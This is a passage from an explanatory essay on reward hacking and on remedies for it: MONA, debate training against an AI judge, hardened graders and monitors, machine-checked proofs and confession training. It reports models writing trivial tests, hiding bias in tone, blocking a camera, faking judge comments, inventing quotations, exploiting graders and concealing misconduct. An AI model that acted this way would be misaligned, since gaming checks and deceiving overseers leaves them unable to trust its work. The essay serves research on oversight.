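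- **Writing one's own tests.** A model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program, which it had to get past those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the task. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and poor programs with high scores. MONA's scores were lower, but its programs did better on proper tests that the model never saw.
- **Judging loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. After ordinary training, the rewrites avoided mentioning nationality but described identical finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the decisions followed the tone. Under MONA, changing the nationality made no difference.
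- **Blocking a camera.** A grid-world agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera then ended the game. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

In the loan experiment, when the researchers based their approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each rewrite, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone, where the frozen copy could pick it up. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems sensible, not on how it turned out.

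Judging by foresight conflicts with another proposed remedy. Some researchers want to counter flattery by showing raters a simulation of what happens after the advice, since a shopper who sees a recommended phone fail to connect to 5G won't praise the assistant. That helps with a single misleading answer, but it gives an agent that acts over many steps a reason to steer the consequences too. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge actions by foresight and leave single-step tricks to other methods.

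MONA leaves many loopholes open. A model can still write a program that looks up the expected answers, and it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody understands in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues think that current systems probably don't need MONA and recommend better monitoring for now. Their tests were contrived, and in the programming task they told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

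### Training against a critic

An AI judge that reads only the agent's answer hears only one side. *Debate* adds a second model that argues the answer is wrong, an idea that dates from 2018. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested it during training, which matters because a trick that works once on a judge may spread only when training rewards it. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with an AI judge in place of human raters.)

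The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems and reserved the true answers for measurement. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash against a fixed judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In the basic debate, the model writes a solution as "Alice" and a critique as "Bob". The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer.

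Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her answers did this when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it accepted more without checking. A post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a single model trained on the AI judge learned to hack it in every set-up the team tried.

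| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. That percentage is the ratio of two small differences, and the researchers trained on the true answers only once, so I wouldn't rely on it.

Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result. Developers use an AI judge when they have no answer key, and without a key they can't tell when accuracy has started to fall. But debate training was slower, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable and only about half of each batch trained Alice.

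Bob tried to hack the judge too. In early experiments, his critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalized him for writing fewer than 50 or more than 150 visible words. He still used bold type and capitals, and against a deliberately weakened judge he invented quotations from Alice's solution. The word limit makes it harder for Bob to win with long, empty critiques, but it can also stop him from explaining a subtle error. In a similar experiment by other researchers, which the paper discusses, accuracy also rose, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

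The other variations help to show what made the difference:

- **A weaker judge.** The researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and held its replies to under fifty words, and it was hacked sooner. Letting Alice answer Bob's critique brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge.
- **Two solutions side by side.** Asking the judge to pick the better of two answers, with no critic, led to faster hacking than showing it one.
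- **A critic that doesn't learn.** An outside model that didn't train alongside Alice gave no improvement over having no critic.
- **A critic that argues for the truth.** The researchers used the true answers to reward Bob for bringing the judge to the right verdict, and he improved only slowly. When they had him classify the solutions himself, he learned to do it well, so he could recognise the truth but struggled to get it across.

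A more basic objection is that checking one disputed step may not settle what the judge was told to decide, which was whether Alice's *final answer* was correct. If Bob proves that her fourth step is wrong, the answer may still be right, because the step didn't matter or because she was lucky. The judge then has to work out the answer itself, although debate was meant to let it check one step instead of the whole solution. The researchers acknowledge this. They could tell the judge to reject any solution with a proven error, which would reward Bob for finding one, but the judge would then also reject correct answers whose solutions contain harmless errors.

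Mathematics is also a favourable subject for debate. There is no answer key for whether an email to a hospital is fair, so persuasion could count for more there. Debate also assumes that both sides want to win. The team notes that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before models become misaligned.

### Running the work instead of reading about it

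In a debate, the judge still decides from what the two sides write. For software, the certifier can run the product, ideally on tests that the agent hasn't seen. NIST, the US government's standards agency, reports that when one evaluator blocked its agents from a website that hosted many of the test questions, their performance dropped by about 15%.

Hiding the tests isn't enough if the agent can access the program that runs them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats everything an agent writes as potentially hostile. Its grader rebuilds the software from source, runs it under an account that can neither read the expected answers nor write the reward, and shuts down the agent's processes before calculating the score. If the tests fail to run, the agent gets zero, so it can't pass by breaking them. *Multi-step SWE* also tested its graders with submissions designed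 to score without doing the work. *Gaia2* tested its verifier by altering correct runs in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, then comparing the results with the expected verdicts.

Such precautions can work. Agents tried to exploit the grader at least once on 15 of the 20 very long programming tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), but no exploit earned a reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so agents had a strong incentive to cheat. The paper also cites an audit of five other benchmarks that found exploitable graders in more than 15% of tasks.

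The Qwen team at Alibaba describes the limits of this approach in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). A certifier for training should be easy to run at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to game. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are also easy to run at scale and check more, but a model that keeps improving learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers check a lot and are hard to game, but there aren't enough of them.

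Hidden tests can also be wrong. The team found programming tasks whose instructions referred to private conversations, and tests that required the original author's spelling mistakes. An agent can pass these by finding the published solution online, but not by working honestly. In the team's training runs, agents that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each run and penalises suspicious steps, such as looking up the original fix. A reviewing agent regularly searches new runs for tricks the monitor doesn't yet cover. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed using a monitored shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

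The monitor that shaped the training also produced these impressive figures, so any trick it missed would be counted as a clean pass. Uesato's tampering detector looked perfect until an agent trained against it, and the team's regular updates are meant to address that problem. They conclude that no fixed reward can stay effective as the model improves, so the developer has to keep investing in a better certifier.

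For web pages, the team relied even less on the agent's own account of its work. A judge that read the code and looked at screenshots gave higher marks to longer code, and the model learned to write increasingly long code. A replacement judge that clicked through each page in a real browser didn't cause this. For whole software projects, the team had an AI agent inspect the result, with mixed success. The inspector often read the code without running it, sometimes fixed faults before grading the work, and sometimes made excuses for failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of several versions 67% of the time, up from 58%, but the next and most detailed set lowered this to 60%.

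The team is more optimistic about users, whom it calls the most faithful certifiers and fairly hard to game. Training on reactions from its company's own engineers raised one private benchmark score by 13 points. A professional programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but somebody seeking comfort has no comparable test. This difference may explain why the team's view seems to conflict with the case of the therapy chatbot that learned to pick out gullible users.

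### Proofs and panels

A machine-checked proof is a certificate that an agent can't obtain through persuasion. The agent supplies a program and a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property, such as never overwriting another program's memory. A small checking program checks whether every step of the proof follows from the ones before it. This process is mechanical however hard the proof was to find, so neither confident wording nor the agent's ability affects the check.

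The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide such properties for every possible program. The checker doesn't need to do this, because the developer can require a program that comes with a proof.

Formal proof requires someone to state in mathematics what the software should do, and a proof of the wrong statement is as useless as the empty file that passed a format check. It may be possible to prove that the software calculates night-shift supplements according to a given table, but not that the hospital will have no cause to regret the purchase.

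Adding judges is easier but helps less. Zhou's panel of three AI judges still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When the Qwen team took the majority of five votes from one model instead of three, the model's score for judging whether tests matched their instructions rose only from 75 to 78 out of 100. Similar judges tend to make the same mistakes. A test, a browser session and a record of the agent's actions fail for different reasons, so one of them is more likely to catch what the others miss.

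### Rewarding the confession separately

All these remedies try to prevent false certificates. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers instead trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a *confession*, a separate account of whether it had kept to the letter and spirit of its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and it did not affect the reward for the answer. An agent that faked a test result therefore keeps any reward it got for the fake, and gets more reward for admitting it than for hiding it.

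The model often confessed to misconduct that it had concealed in its main answer, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. The payroll firm could read a confession such as "I told the director that the software handles night shifts without checking" and call the hospital before the first payroll run.

Neither confession nor inoculation prompting removes the reward for cheating. Confessions also need their own certifier, and OpenAI's method relies on it being easier to tell the truth than to tell a lie the grader would believe. This is plausible when the cheating is blatant and clearly recorded, but less so for a slanted sales pitch. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed.

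### How able the certifier has to be

The remedies make different demands on a certifier who is less capable than the agent.

| Remedy | What the certifier must be able to do | What a much abler agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Judge a proposed action and its consequences correctly | Propose actions whose harm the certifier can't foresee |
| MONA | Tell whether the next step seems useful | Make a single bad step look useful |
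| Debate | Recognise a sound criticism after hearing it | Win by bluster, as either player |
| Hidden tests | Think of the right tests and keep them out of reach | Find the tests, or fail where nobody tested |
| Machine-checked proof | State the requirement exactly | Exploit a gap in the statement |
| Confession | Compare the confession with the record | Write a false confession that fits the record |

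MONA has the most attractive way of failing. If the overseer can't follow a clever plan, the agent doesn't learn it, so the developer loses performance before losing control. This holds only while the overseer withholds approval from steps they don't understand, but people tend to approve such steps.

In an earlier study, people working with a chatbot answered difficult factual questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined that study and found that the people who exchanged the fewest messages with the chatbot did best. They had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's word on the rest. In a new experiment, GPT-3.5 scored 75% alone and people using it scored 69%. People who also saw its arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, which wasn't reliably different from the model alone.

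As the model improves, a person who defers in this way scores higher but checks less and less. Debate is the only remedy here that gives the certifier help that improves with the agent, because the critic is the same model as the agent it criticises. The mathematics experiment tested this with a judge that could at first solve slightly more of the problems than the model, though the model soon overtook it. The experiment does not show how the judge would handle an argument it could not follow.
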